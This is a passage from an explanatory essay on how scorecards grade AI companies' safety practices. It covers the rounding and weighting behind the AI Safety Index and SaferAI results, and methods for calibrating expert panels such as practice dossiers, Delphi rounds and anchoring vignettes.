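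Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both received a D- for safety frameworks without having published one, partly because reviewers gave them credit for having dedicated safety teams. DeepSeek and Mistral haven't published a framework either, and they received an F. xAI published one and received a D, one grade above Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. If the lowest level had been defined as "no published framework", all four companies without one would have received the same grade.

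The same domain also shows how hard it is to interpret a letter grade if you are used to percentages. The institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for this domain, but its own reviewers do the scoring. They gave Anthropic a B-, which looks like decent work, while SaferAI gave it 34%, which looks like a failed exam. Anthropic's policy had changed since SaferAI's rating, but the reviewers thought the new version was weaker in an important respect, its commitment to pause, so the change hardly explains the better-looking result.

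### Where a C+ begins

The institute converts each letter grade to a number, such as 3.7 for an A-, 3.3 for a B+ and 0.7 for a D-, then averages the numbers and converts the result back into a letter. OpenAI's average was 2.31 in the Winter 2025 edition, which became a C+. In Summer 2026 its average was 2.28, which the scorecard shows as a C with an arrow pointing down, but the results section of the same report lists it as a C+.

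A C+ is worth 2.3, so both letters are defensible. If a company has to reach 2.3 to earn a C+, OpenAI misses it by 0.02. If the average goes to the nearest letter, OpenAI has a C+ with room to spare. The institute doesn't explain its rule where it describes the grading, but all nine overall grades on the scorecard fit the practice of rounding down. The choice matters for more companies than OpenAI:

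| Company | Score | Letter on the scorecard | Nearest letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

Six of the nine letters would change. Two of the institute's findings would change with them, namely that no company scored above a C+ and that three companies failed. Under the other rule, Anthropic has a B- and only Mistral fails. Neither rule is wrong, but anyone who quotes the letters should know that they depend on one. (The Future of Life Institute lists values only for whole letters on the index's web page, which makes a C+ harder still to interpret.)

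OpenAI's fall, from 2.31 to 2.28, is also tiny. If five reviewers graded each domain, OpenAI would have thirty grades. Lowering one of those grades by a single step, such as from a B to a B-, would reduce the domain score by 0.06 and the overall score by 0.01, so three such steps would produce the whole fall. The panel had also gained a new member, and the institute had added two indicators, on safety incidents and on military use. Any of these could have moved OpenAI's score by 0.03 without OpenAI changing anything, so the downward arrow is very weak evidence that its practices got worse.

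Companies with the same letter grade can also have different scores. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a C+ for risk assessment, yet the institute names OpenAI as the leader in that domain. The ranking must come from the underlying numerical scores, and the overall scores suggest that such differences may be small.

### A rubric that measures effort against the stakes

The rubric that Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung proposed in 2024 also uses letters from A to F, but with more written guidance. It has seven criteria and 21 indicators that make the criteria more concrete. They didn't grade any company with it.

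The grades in the 2024 rubric, like SaferAI's levels, have general descriptions that apply to every criterion. But SaferAI's raters judge how fully a framework covers a subject, while raters using the 2024 rubric judge whether the company's effort is commensurate with the stakes. That requires an opinion about how high the stakes are. If two experts agree on every detail of a framework, but one puts the chance of a catastrophe from AI at 1% and the other at 20%, the second will probably give a lower grade. The level descriptions don't provide a way to resolve the disagreement.

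Stelling and colleagues make a different objection, that a criterion like robustness describes a good property but doesn't specify which practices would satisfy it. Partly for that reason, they wrote 65 narrower criteria, and they expect frameworks that do well on these to do well on the broader rubric too. That isn't certain, because by their own account a company can satisfy their criteria with processes that don't work, while a rater grading a framework's credibility has to consider whether its processes would work. Raters are likely to agree more when using the narrow criteria, though the broad ones come closer to what the public wants to know.

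### Scorecards with only two levels

The Foundation Model Transparency Index uses a list of specific questions about what a company has disclosed. Its researchers score each question 1 or 0, with no levels in between, for a total out of 100.

The first question in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, one of the index's company reports, is how the developer acquires the data for its model. Anthropic gets a 1. Beside the score, the report quotes the Claude 4 system card, which lists public web pages, data from other firms and paid contractors, data from users who had opted in, and data Anthropic generated itself. Anthropic would presumably have received the same score for naming more objectionable sources, since the score depends only on whether it has explained where its data comes from.

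Scores on this index vary much more than SaferAI's. IBM has 95 points, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney have 14 each, according to Exame. One likely reason is that a company can fully meet a requirement to publish a fact, whereas SaferAI's 100% requires exceptional depth and rigour.

The index's average score was 37 points in its first edition in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. Some of the drop in 2025 may reflect the addition of new companies rather than less disclosure by those already in the index. The 2025 edition covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, and at least two of them scored low.

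The study of the White House commitments uses the same design. With only two levels, raters can't crowd their scores in the middle or disagree about what "partially addressed" means, but they can still disagree about what counts as a yes. On the question "Did outsiders test the model before release?", a company that gives a government institute months of full access gets a 1, and so does a company that gives a consultant an afternoon. Researchers can deal with this by adding questions about access, time and freedom to publish, much as the White House study turned eight pledges into 30 questions. But if every question counts the same, adding questions about a subject also gives it more weight. A subject with six questions has three times the influence of a subject with two, even if no one thinks it is three times as important.

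Yes-or-no questions therefore suit things that a company either has or lacks, such as a published whistleblowing policy. They work much less well for judging the policy's quality, where a few written levels are worth the extra disagreement.

### Why Meta is ahead of Google DeepMind on one scorecard only

SaferAI scores Meta a point above Google DeepMind. The AI Safety Index scores DeepMind well above Meta, at 2.01 to 1.32, and so does Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch (2025), which gave DeepMind 21% and Meta 5% in July of that year.

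SaferAI's result breaks down as follows:

| Dimension | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 23% | 22% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 27% | 21% |
| Risk treatment | 20% | 27% |
| Risk governance | 15% | 11% |
| Overall | 21% | 20% |

Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework is more explicit about how harm could occur. It describes scenarios, such as an AI system that breaks into a well-protected corporate network without human help, and lists the abilities a model would need for each. This earned Meta 41% for risk modelling, the highest score in the industry. Meta also makes more detailed commitments about monitoring its models after release. DeepMind relies more on phrases like "may be updated if deemed necessary", which SaferAI marks down.

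The lead depends on how much each of the four dimensions counts, and they all count equally. DeepMind is seven points ahead on risk treatment, which covers the measures a company takes to prevent harm, including protecting model weights. If risk treatment counted for 35% and the other three dimensions shared the rest equally, DeepMind would be just ahead overall.

AI Lab Watch gives most of its weight to things other than the threat scenarios in a company's policy document. The largest of its seven categories is risk assessment, at 27% of the total. DeepMind scored 29% in that category and Meta scored 1%, which accounts for nearly eight of the sixteen points between their overall scores. Meta scored zero in four categories, and most of its overall 5% comes from safety research, where it scored 28% in a category worth 14% of the total. Detailed threat scenarios could hardly have made up for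 Meta's low scores elsewhere.

Stelling and colleagues attribute the reversal to this difference in scope. That seems right for AI Lab Watch, but it can't be the whole explanation for the AI Safety Index. DeepMind scores higher than Meta in all six of the index's domains, including safety frameworks, where the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's own indicators. DeepMind has a C in that domain and Meta has a C-.

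One possible reason is that the reviewers had newer documents. DeepMind had extended its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers didn't intend) and the use of models inside the company. But Meta had also published a more detailed version of its own framework, so it's unclear which company the updates helped more.

The reviewers' comments suggest instead that the weights explain the difference. They praised Meta for "strong threat modeling" and DeepMind for matching security measures to levels of danger. SaferAI's scores show the same strengths, Meta's under risk identification and DeepMind's under risk treatment. The two groups may well agree about what each company does well and disagree about how much it matters, though the reviewers also faulted Meta's treatment of chemical and biological risks. To test this, a few of the institute's reviewers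 could use SaferAI's checklists to score the same versions of both frameworks that SaferAI scored. If they also put Meta ahead, the difference came from the weights or from the documents each group had scored. If they still preferred DeepMind, they must be reading the levels differently from SaferAI's researchers.

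## How is a panel calibrated on a benchmark case?

Calibrating a panel means getting its members to use the scale in the same way. Organisers can use a benchmark case to do this in two ways before the real scoring. They can tell the raters what the case scores and ask them to place every company relative to it. They can also have the raters score the case themselves, compare their results with a reference score and the reasons for it, and practise on further cases until they largely agree.

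### Telling raters the score

In the 1950s the psychologist S. S. Stevens measured how strong sensations feel by giving people a fixed standard. He might play a tone, call its loudness 10, and ask people to number other tones in proportion, so that one that seemed twice as loud would get a 20. This method, *magnitude estimation*, provides the modulus that participants in the jury experiments lacked.

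An AI panel could do the same with a description of a company and an announcement that its score is 5. If a rater sees quality *b* in the benchmark case and quality *q* in a real company, the real company's score is 5 × *q*/*b*, so the rater's own idea of what deserves a 10 no longer affects it. Weber and Adeyemi gave the same company a 6 and a 3 only because they had different ideas of a 10. If both see a quality of 25 in the benchmark case and 30 in the company, both now give it a 6.

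The raters still have to agree about the benchmark case. If Adeyemi puts it at 20 instead of 25, she gives the company 7.5, and all her other scores are also a quarter higher than Weber's. The organisers won't notice, because nobody has scored the benchmark case. It's also doubtful that people can judge proportions of safety as they judge loudness. A rater may be confident that one company is safer than another without knowing whether it is 20% safer or twice as safe.

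Raters who are only told the case's score also don't learn the reasons for it, such as whether it got a 5 for good testing despite poor security or for good security despite poor testing. Telling them the score takes a page of reading, which will appeal to a busy panel, but raters learn more about the scale if they practise using it, and the organisers learn more about the raters.

### Learning the score by practice

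The best-studied form of practice is *frame-of-reference training*, which the psychologists Bernardin and Buckley proposed in 1981 for people who rate employees. They recommended it for raters with idiosyncratic standards, according to *The effects of frame-of-reference and rater error training* (1990). In *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?*, Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud (2019) explain that raters first use job descriptions to work out what a job demands. They then rate a fictitious employee and justify their ratings, after which the trainer reveals the correct ratings and the group debates the discrepancies.

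An older kind of training taught raters to avoid errors such as halo and leniency. It reduces these errors, but Rosales Sánchez and colleagues note that it can also make ratings less accurate. For example, a rater warned about leniency may mark down a company that deserves its high score. Advice to use the whole scale has the same drawback unless the subjects differ widely. Most AI companies do poorly on most of SaferAI's criteria, so a rater who spread out their scores would invent differences.

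An AI panel first needs a case to practise on. An invented company is usually better than a real one, because the raters have no opinion of it yet and nobody will lobby over its score. It should have a mixed record, so that raters can't score it on a general impression. The employee in the video that Rosales Sánchez and colleagues used, for example, did well on three working days and badly on two. The case should also be hard to place on the scale. *Guidelines*, a set of recommendations for doctors who assess trainees with patients, points out that assessors easily recognise outstanding and very weak performance but have trouble with performance in between.

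Raters can't learn a whole scale from one case. *Teaching raters to see*, a recent paper on training assessors in the health professions, describes frame-of-reference training as using examples from several levels of performance. Using several cases should also reduce the risk that a single one distorts raters' later scores.

The organisers then write a dossier in the same format as the real evidence, because raters who practise on a tidy summary won't have practised working through documents that contradict each other. The Future of Life Institute's grading sheets are a good model. For each indicator, they describe what it covers and why it matters, then present the evidence on each company, with company documents first where possible and survey answers clearly marked. The survey covers each outside tester's financial, governance and commercial ties to the company. A practice dossier should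 include such details, along with the gaps and evasive wording that raters will meet later.

The reference score should come from a few experts who don't sit on the panel. They score the dossier separately, discuss their differences, and write down which passage they used to judge each requirement. Researchers sometimes call the result a "true score", but Rosales Sánchez and colleagues prefer "true score estimate", since it is still the opinion of experts. If these experts can't agree, the organisers should rewrite the dossier or the level descriptions before showing either to the panel.

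### A dossier for an invented developer

Suppose the panel uses the five-level scale for outside testing, has decided that "release" means release to the public, and gives each company the highest level whose requirements it fully meets. Its practice case is an invented developer called Larkfield:

| Source | Evidence on outside testing |
|---|---|
| Larkfield's system card | An outside group, Fenwick, tested the model L-3 for sixteen days before its public release. Fenwick had a version without safety filters or refusal training. |
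| Larkfield's answers to the panel's survey | Larkfield paid Fenwick a fee but owns no part of it. Fenwick may publish its findings after Larkfield has checked them for details that would help attackers. |
| Fenwick's website | A four-page report, with a note that Larkfield removed a section on cyberattacks. |
| Larkfield's safety framework | "Leadership will take outside findings into account when it decides on a release." |
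| A newspaper article | According to two former employees, staff across the company used L-3 for five weeks before the outside tests began. |

The reference score is 2. Fenwick tested the model before its public release, so Larkfield scores above level 1. Fenwick had deep access, but level 3 also requires that testers can publish freely, and Larkfield removed a section. Larkfield's promise to take findings "into account" isn't binding, so it would miss level 4 as well. Raters may disagree about whether sixteen days is long enough to count as deep access, but Larkfield would get a 2 either way.

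Each of the five panellists scores the dossier alone, and notes which requirements Larkfield meets and the passage that supports each judgement. Adeyemi and one colleague give it a 2. Weber gives it a 3, because Larkfield does more than most of the industry. Osei also gives it a 3, because he read the survey answer about security checks and overlooked the note on Fenwick's website. Moreau gives it a 1, because she thinks a model can do harm as soon as a whole company is using it, so tests that start five weeks later come too late.

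The organisers should ask for these explanations before they reveal the reference score. Otherwise some raters will drop their reasons when they see that their scores differ from it, and the organisers won't hear them. Osei's explanation shows that he missed a fact, and he changes his score once somebody points to the note. Weber compared Larkfield with its competitors instead of with the scale's fixed requirements, so he needs a reminder of how the scale works. Moreau knows the facts and understands the scale, but she disagrees with the panel's definition of release.

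If Weber and Osei move to 2 and Moreau stays at 1, the average drops from 2.2 to 1.8. Both averages are 0.2 away from the reference score, but in the first, Weber's and Osei's mistakenly high scores more than offset Moreau's low one. The organisers can either ask Moreau to apply the panel's definition and record her dissent, or reopen the definition.

Scoring Larkfield again would mostly test whether the raters remember the answer, so a second dossier with different facts is a better test. It might describe a company that lets its testers publish whatever they like but gives them only the public version of the model. If the panel agrees on that dossier too, it can begin the real scoring.

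Raters can also drift during the scoring. *Using Multifacet Rasch Analysis to Examine the Effectiveness of Rater Training*, an analysis of people learning to rate crews, found that several trainees rated particular crews inconsistently, but did not establish how consistent raters remain after training. Organisers can check for drift by including a practice case among the real ones, if they disguise it well enough. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues needed the same people to judge the same performance three times, so they filmed their script twice, with the actors in different roles and the working days in a different order. A panel could likewise rename Larkfield and rearrange its documents. If the panel scores only nine famous companies, though, raters will notice a tenth they have never heard of and know it is a test, even if they don't recognise the facts.

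If Weber gives the disguised company a 3 after giving Larkfield a 2, the organisers can ask him to look again at the companies he scored most recently. They could also correct his scores statistically, using short invented cases called vignettes.

### Does practice make raters more accurate?

Researchers usually measure a rater's accuracy by how close the rater's scores are to those of experts. In *Rater training for performance appraisal* (1994), Woehr and Huffcutt combined the results of earlier studies of four kinds of training. As Rosales Sánchez and colleagues report, frame-of-reference training improved accuracy by 0.83 standard deviations. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the average trained rater did better than about 80% of untrained ones.

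Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, repeated the analysis with over four times as many studies and also concluded that the training works. They estimated its effect at 0.50, which puts the average trained rater ahead of about 69% of untrained ones. This is lower than the earlier estimate, which may be due to the number and size of the studies or to how accuracy was measured. The lower estimate is probably the better guide because it rests on much more evidence.

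Roch and colleagues also found that training improves some kinds of accuracy more than others. One of the largest gains was on a measure by the psychologist Walter Borman, which correlates a rater's scores with the experts' scores. Correlation ignores severity, so a rater who scores everyone two points lower than the experts do still correlates perfectly with them. Training may therefore do more to help raters tell good subjects from bad ones than to reduce general harshness, which was the only difference between Adeyemi's scores and Weber's.

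It isn't clear which part of the training improves ratings. *Rater training* (McCusker and Hauenstein, 2017) compared its components with a more demanding control group than earlier studies had used. Repeated practice ratings made raters more accurate, and feedback on those ratings increased the gain. Instruction about standards made raters agree more with one another but didn't make them more accurate than the control group. For a panel scoring AI developers that has an afternoon for training, this suggests scoring several short dossiers, with feedback after each, and keeping the lecture on the scale brief.

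The experiment by Rosales Sánchez and colleagues fits this only in part. They trained 85 psychology students, in groups of 15 to 19, and later 42 employees. People who received all the main kinds of training combined came closest to the experts' ratings of how well an office worker did the assigned tasks. Training made no difference to the students' ratings of how far the worker helped colleagues and the organisation, but it did make a difference to the employees' ratings. Everyone got better at noticing what happened in a film each time they took the test, whatever their training.

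Giving raters better wording without any practice has mixed results. Clark and Rooney (2021), in *Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance*, tested this with two groups of handlers and trainers of explosives-search dogs, one of 16 people and one of 11. The raters scored five short videos for each of 11 traits on a bare scale from 1 to 5, then five more with a sentence describing each level. Agreement improved for motivation and independence, stayed the same for control and got worse for distraction, perhaps because a 5 was a bad score for distraction but a good one for most other traits. The two sets of videos differed, which may explain some of the changes.

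Many training experiments use students, who have few fixed opinions about the work they rate. Professors who have spent years on AI safety are more like the 47 surgeons in a randomised trial by Maniar, in *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*. Some received frame-of-reference training, and all of them then assessed trainees stitching and tying knots. The training had no significant effect. A trial of this size could miss a modest benefit, but stitching is also much simpler to judge than a company's safety practices. Practice didn't give the three psychiatrists a common standard either. *Guidelines* takes a similar view of medical assessors, who develop their own criteria over years of practice. Training can reduce the resulting differences but not eliminate them.

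Teachers who mark essays have used practice cases on a much larger scale. Experienced markers agree on the marks for a set of real essays, often called sample scripts, and new markers practise on them. *Rater Training for Scoring Rubrics* describes a workbook in which new markers of English compositions could compare their judgements with experienced markers' comments on the same texts. The new markers became more confident, but that doesn't show they became more accurate. In a more ambitious programme, 13 new markers trained for two months with over 1,700 pieces of writing and helped to revise the wording of the scale.

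An AI panel couldn't copy that programme, because only about a dozen companies have published safety frameworks and the experts wouldn't spend two months on it. But its combination of practice and rewriting would suit a small panel well. Moreau's objection to the definition of release came from trying to use the scale, and the organisers can still change the definition before any real company's score depends on it.

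### Agreement without accuracy

Training may teach raters only to copy the trainer. If researchers define accuracy as closeness to the experts' scores, a rater who imitates the experts will look accurate even if the experts are wrong. *Evaluating Frame-of-Reference Rater Training Effectiveness Using Performance Schema Accuracy* found that training moved people's idea of good performance closer to a reference version, and that people whose idea was closer to it rated more accurately. This could be evidence that the training works as intended, or it could only show that people who think more like the experts give scores more like theirs.

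Conformity can even make a panel's average worse. Suppose each of seven raters is typically wrong by one level, but their errors are independent. Many of the errors cancel out, and the average is typically wrong by only 1/√7, or about 0.38 of a level. Now suppose training reduces each rater's own error to 0.4, but the reference score behind the training was half a level too high and all seven learn that mistake. The typical error of the average is then √(0.5² + 0.4²/7), or about 0.52. The raters agree far better than before and their joint result is less accurate. (Untrained raters can share mistakes too, for instance if they all admire the same company, so training doesn't always lose this comparison.)

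How much this matters depends on the criterion. For Larkfield, the reference score follows from the level descriptions and the facts in the dossier, so Osei gives up no independent insight when he stops overlooking a sentence. But if a criterion asks whether a company's effort is commensurate with the stakes, the reference score is just other experts' opinion of the stakes, and training a panel to match it would remove the diversity of opinion that made the panel worth having. Organisers can reasonably train raters towards a fixed answer on the first kind of criterion. On the second, they should use practice cases to reveal disagreements, and leave them unresolved if necessary.

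A *Delphi study* is designed to let experts learn from one another without pressure to conform. Alaga and colleagues suggest it as one way to apply their rubric for safety frameworks. Each expert first grades the frameworks alone and gives reasons. The organisers then send everyone the combined grades and a summary of the reasons, without names. The experts discuss these in a workshop and may then change their grades. The organisers can repeat the process until the experts agree, but they don't have to, and the final report also covers any remaining disagreements.

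Anonymity helps because panellists can't favour a famous colleague's argument over a good one from someone junior. If the Larkfield panel had worked this way, the others would have read the argument that internal use can do harm before any outside test begins, but they wouldn't have known whether Moreau or the panel's most eminent member had written it. Some might have moved towards her answer. Training with a fixed reference score makes that much less likely, because the trainer has already said that her answer is wrong.

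The protection isn't complete. Alaga and colleagues warn that participants may follow "leading" experts instead of the strongest arguments, and once people meet in a workshop, they can usually guess who holds which view. A panel could keep the discussion anonymous by holding it in writing. Even then, someone who sees that six colleagues gave a B may drop a well-founded D to avoid standing out. Organisers can ask everyone who changes a grade to name the fact or argument that persuaded them, and can publish the grades from before and after the discussion. If many grades move towards the middle and few people can say why, the new agreement is weak evidence that the grades are right.

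Delphi studies also take a lot of time and coordination, which can lead to low response rates. If experts apply the seven criteria to nine companies, each expert has to give 63 grades in every round. A single practice case needs only seven, so a panel could run full Delphi rounds on that case and then have each member grade the real companies once, individually.

### Do AI scorecards calibrate their raters?

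The groups behind the two most detailed scorecards of AI companies' safety practices do not report calibrating raters on a benchmark case. The Future of Life Institute's account of how it produces the AI Safety Index describes shared evidence and grading scales but no common practice case. Stelling and colleagues describe none for SaferAI's ratings either. They relied on checking the scores for consistency afterwards, and when a company updated its framework during the assessment, they rescored the affected criteria and reviewed the other companies' scores. Either group may have held practice sessions without mentioning them, and the producers of a smaller scorecard may have held them too.

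SaferAI probably needs a practice case less than the institute does, because its researchers work together and can settle differences as they come up. The institute reports that existential safety is the industry's weakest domain. That may well be true, but not every reviewer grades every domain, and those who grade existential safety could also be harsher than the rest. If all seven reviewers graded an invented company in all six domains, the institute could directly compare how harshly they grade. It could also use the case to show a new reviewer how the others grade, and give the panel a disguised version in a later edition to see whether its standards have changed.

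The rubric by Alaga and colleagues comes closest to including practice cases. It has a table of sample grades for five hypothetical frameworks, one of which gets an A for transparency and a D for credibility. The table only illustrates what a finished set of grades would look like. The frameworks themselves don't exist, so nobody can practise grading them. Writing even two of the five would give practice cases to any panel that uses the rubric.

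An invented company such as Larkfield would also ease the confidentiality problem, because reviewers would have little reason to hide what they think of it. The institute could publish all seven reviewers' grades and reasons, and readers would see for the first time how much the reviewers disagree.

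## How can scores be corrected after the experts have given them?

A panel that has no time for practice sessions can let each expert use the scale in their own way, measure how each one uses it, and adjust the scores afterwards. Survey researchers developed this method for questions about politics and health, where they can't train thousands of respondents.

King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, illustrate the problem with an observation by the economist Amartya Sen. People in Kerala live longer than people in any other Indian state, but they also report the most illness. People in Bihar, where lives are short and health care is poor, report the least. Taken literally, these answers would suggest that Bihar is healthier than Kerala.

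King and colleagues propose that respondents also score a few *anchoring vignettes*, short descriptions of invented people, on the same scale they use for themselves. An invented person's health is the same no matter who scores it, so if one respondent gives that person a 2 and another gives a 4, researchers can attribute the difference to how the two use the scale.

### Scoring against two invented companies

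A panel can do the same with vignettes about invented companies. Suppose three experts score real companies on outside testing from 0 to 10, without written levels, and also score two of these vignettes, about Pellworth and Carrick. Pellworth lets one outside group test its models after release and writes the public summary itself. Carrick gives two outside groups a month with each model before release, switches off the safety filters for them, and lets them publish what they find.

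The organisers then replace each expert's score for a real company with its position among that expert's own vignette scores. The corrected score is 1 if the company is below the weaker vignette, 2 if it is level with it, 3 if it is between the two, 4 if it is level with the stronger vignette and 5 if it is above it. All three experts give the same real company a 4:

| Expert | Pellworth (weaker) | Carrick (stronger) | Real company | Corrected score |
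|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osei | 2 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Lindqvist | 4 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Moreau | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The experts disagree about the company, even though they gave it the same raw score. Lindqvist thinks it is no better than one that allows outside tests only after release, while Moreau thinks it does better than Carrick.

The correction can also show that an apparent disagreement isn't real, as with Weber's 6 and Adeyemi's 3. If Adeyemi gives the vignettes a 2 and a 4, Weber gives them a 4 and an 8, because Weber's scores are always double Adeyemi's. Both experts have then rated the real company between the two vignettes, so it gets a corrected score of 3 from each.

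The five-value rule gives a company just above Pellworth the same 3 as one just below Carrick. King and colleagues also describe a simplified version for continuous scores that keeps the distances between the company and the vignettes. If *y* is the score for the real subject and *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the scores for the weaker and stronger vignettes, the corrected score is (*y* − *z*₁)/(*z*₂ − *z*₁). Pellworth is therefore 0 and Carrick is 1 for every expert. The company gets 0.5 from Osei, 0 from Lindqvist and 1.5 from Moreau, and Weber and Adeyemi both put theirs at 0.5. Unlike the five-value rule, this version assumes that each expert's scale has equal steps.

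More vignettes also give a finer scale. With *J* vignettes there are 2*J* + 1 possible positions, so five vignettes allow eleven. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide for survey researchers, recommends spacing the vignettes evenly across the range of answers that people give about the real subjects. If every real company did worse than Pellworth, for example, they would all get a 1.

Some experts will give both vignettes the same score. If an expert gives Pellworth, Carrick and the real company a 5 each, the company ties with both vignettes, so its corrected score could be 2, 3 or 4. A company the expert scores 7 still has a corrected score of 5, and one scored 3 still has a corrected score of 1. King and colleagues also treat vignettes scored in the wrong order as ties, so if an expert gives Pellworth a 6, Carrick a 4 and the real company a 5, the corrected score could again be 2, 3 or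 4.

A few vague answers do less harm in a survey of thousands than in a panel of seven, but the panel's organisers can ask the expert why he put the two descriptions in that order. He may have mixed them up. Or he may think that Carrick is reckless to give outsiders a model without safety filters, in which case he chose the order deliberately and the organisers have learned that outside testing means something different to him.

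Experiments in *Improving Anchoring Vignettes* found that merging the two questions into one direct comparison, which here would mean asking each expert whether the company is better or worse than Pellworth, made answers less consistent and less informative. The researchers behind the 2009 guide had also tried asking people which vignette they most resembled, but people struggled to keep all the vignettes in mind. Experts should have less trouble with this because they have only two descriptions to remember, and both are in front of them.

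### Evidence from politics and eyesight

King and colleagues tried the method on 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico. They asked each person how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported having more say, even though Mexicans had recently voted out their ruling party in a free election and nothing similar had happened in China.

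Respondents also scored how much say in government five invented people had, all of whom lacked clean drinking water. Alison had the most say, because her neighbours were about to vote out their representative over the issue, and Moses had the least, because he couldn't vote and suffered in silence. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below Moses's. After the scores were corrected using these ratings, Mexico came out ahead of China.

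The researchers had no independent measure of political influence, so they judged this reversal by what they already knew about the two countries. They did have one for eyesight, because they gave an eye chart test to a random half of the respondents in surveys in China and Slovakia. The Chinese respondents had considerably worse eyesight. On average, they saw as well at 6 metres as someone with normal vision sees at 10.8 metres, compared with 8.0 metres for the Slovaks. People's own descriptions of their eyesight showed practically no difference between the countries, but after the researchers corrected them with vignettes, they also showed worse eyesight in China.

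These comparisons use averages from large samples, in which many individual errors cancel out. They don't show that the correction is accurate for each person, and each person has a much larger effect on the result in a panel of seven.

### What the correction takes for granted

The method relies on *response consistency*, the assumption that raters use the scale the same way for vignettes and real subjects. In a health survey, the assumption fails if people judge themselves more strictly than the people in the vignettes. Experts on a panel don't score themselves, but they may be more lenient with a real company whose researchers they admire, or harsher on one they distrust.

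According to the 2009 guide, the error left after correction is the rater's severity towards the real subjects minus their severity towards the vignettes. If Adeyemi marks real companies down by two points and invented ones by one and a half, the correction reduces the error from two points to half a point. But if another expert marks invented companies down by two points and is fair to the real ones, the correction makes every real company's score two points too high. The guide describes such cases as rare. They may be less rare among AI experts, who know the real companies well and have never heard of Pellworth.

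A vignette usually contains everything a rater needs, while the file on a real company is missing a lot of evidence. An expert who treats missing evidence as a bad sign will therefore look severe only when scoring real companies. The vignettes should also leave out some evidence, like a practice dossier.

The other assumption is *vignette equivalence*, which means that all raters understand a vignette in the same way, apart from random error. While preparing their surveys, King and colleagues considered a question about someone who could run 20 kilometres, which they expected people to see as a sign of excellent health. But some interviewees in sub-Saharan Africa said that anyone who would consider running that far must be peculiar, if not mentally ill. They would have scored the runner as less healthy than someone who could run only 5 kilometres.

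A less obvious problem arises when experts interpret the description of an AI company differently. Suppose Carrick's tester is a government institute. Two experts each give Pellworth a 2 and a real company a 5. One trusts the institute and gives Carrick an 8, so the real company's corrected score is 3. The other doubts the institute's independence and gives Carrick a 4, so the real company's corrected score is 5. The experts may have agreed about the real company, but their corrected scores for it differ because they disagreed about Carrick.

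Researchers can partly test this assumption by checking whether people put the vignettes in the intended order. In the survey on political influence, the statistical model put the five vignettes in the expected order, although the top two were almost level. This check would have caught the problem with the 20-kilometre runner, but it wouldn't catch the one with Carrick, because both experts still place Carrick above Pellworth. Interviewing the experts about what they noticed in each vignette would probably reveal more.

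Even when both assumptions hold, the correction removes differences in the experts' standards, which readers may want to know about. If the three psychiatrists had scored vignettes, the stricter ones would probably have marked those down too, and the correction would have treated their higher standard as just another way of using the scale. A corrected score of 3 means that a company is better than Pellworth and worse than Carrick, but not necessarily good enough to release a powerful model.

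### Thousands of experts on countries and parties

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), hosted by the University of Gothenburg, is the largest project to correct experts' scores in this way. It has recruited over 5,000 experts to score countries' political institutions, usually for every year since 1900. It aims for at least five experts on each topic in each country, compared with seven on the AI Safety Index panel.

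Experts for the V–Dem project rate how free people are from political killings on a scale from 0 to 4. Every level has a description, but two experts may still disagree about when killings stop being "occasional" (a 2) and become "a few isolated cases" (a 3). To account for this, the project uses a model described in *The V–Dem Measurement Model* (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026). The model assumes that each country has a true position on a continuous line, which each expert perceives with some error. It also assumes that each expert has personal thresholds, the points on the line where one score changes to the next.

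Suppose a country's true position is 0.8. An expert whose threshold between a 2 and a 3 is 0.5 gives it a 3, and an expert whose threshold is 1.0 gives it a 2, even if neither makes an error. The statistical model uses the pattern of scores to estimate the experts' thresholds, the usual size of their errors and the countries' positions. It gives more weight to experts who seem to make smaller errors. This is more elaborate than averaging the experts' scores, which *IRT Models for Expert-Coded Panel Data* (Marquardt and Pemstein, 2018) describes as standard practice.

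The model has trouble comparing countries because most experts score only one. If all five experts on a country give it low scores, the country may be badly governed or the experts may be strict. V-Dem therefore asks experts to score vignettes, and about 80% of returning experts have often done so. It also has about 600 "bridge coders", roughly 12% of all its experts, who score an average of 2.5 countries each. Their scores show how the same expert scores different countries. The model assumes that experts on the same country tend to have similar thresholds, so a few bridge coders can also help to estimate their colleagues' thresholds.

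Where such links are scarce, the estimates stay close to the ordinary average of the scores. The researchers had earlier started from the assumption that every country was near the middle. This worked badly because it pulled the estimates for some northern European countries towards the middle, even though experts had given those countries perfect scores for decades.

V-Dem's experience is also relevant to the two assumptions. After each update, the team looks for vignettes that experts rank inconsistently, and in 2018 it replaced around 20% of the worst-performing ones. Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge that an expert may use different thresholds for different countries, which would violate response consistency, and that their model doesn't yet account for this.

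Experts' standards also depend on what they are used to. V-Dem has historians score the years before 1900, and it asked them to score 1900 to 1920 as well so that it could compare their scores with those of its other experts. Many of the historians scored 1900 to 1920 higher than the other experts did, probably because they were comparing that period with a less democratic century. V-Dem now adjusts for the average difference in those years.

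The Chapel Hill Expert Survey asks experts to place European political parties on scales such as economic left to right. Experts in Sweden and Britain might mean different things by "right-wing". In 2010, the survey included vignettes of invented parties, and *Anchoring the Experts* (Bakker, Edwards and colleagues, 2014) found only limited evidence that experts from different countries used the scale differently. *A global scale of economic left-right party positions*, which adds data from Latin America, the United States and elsewhere, reports statistically significant but small differences, and still advises caution in comparing parties from different regions.

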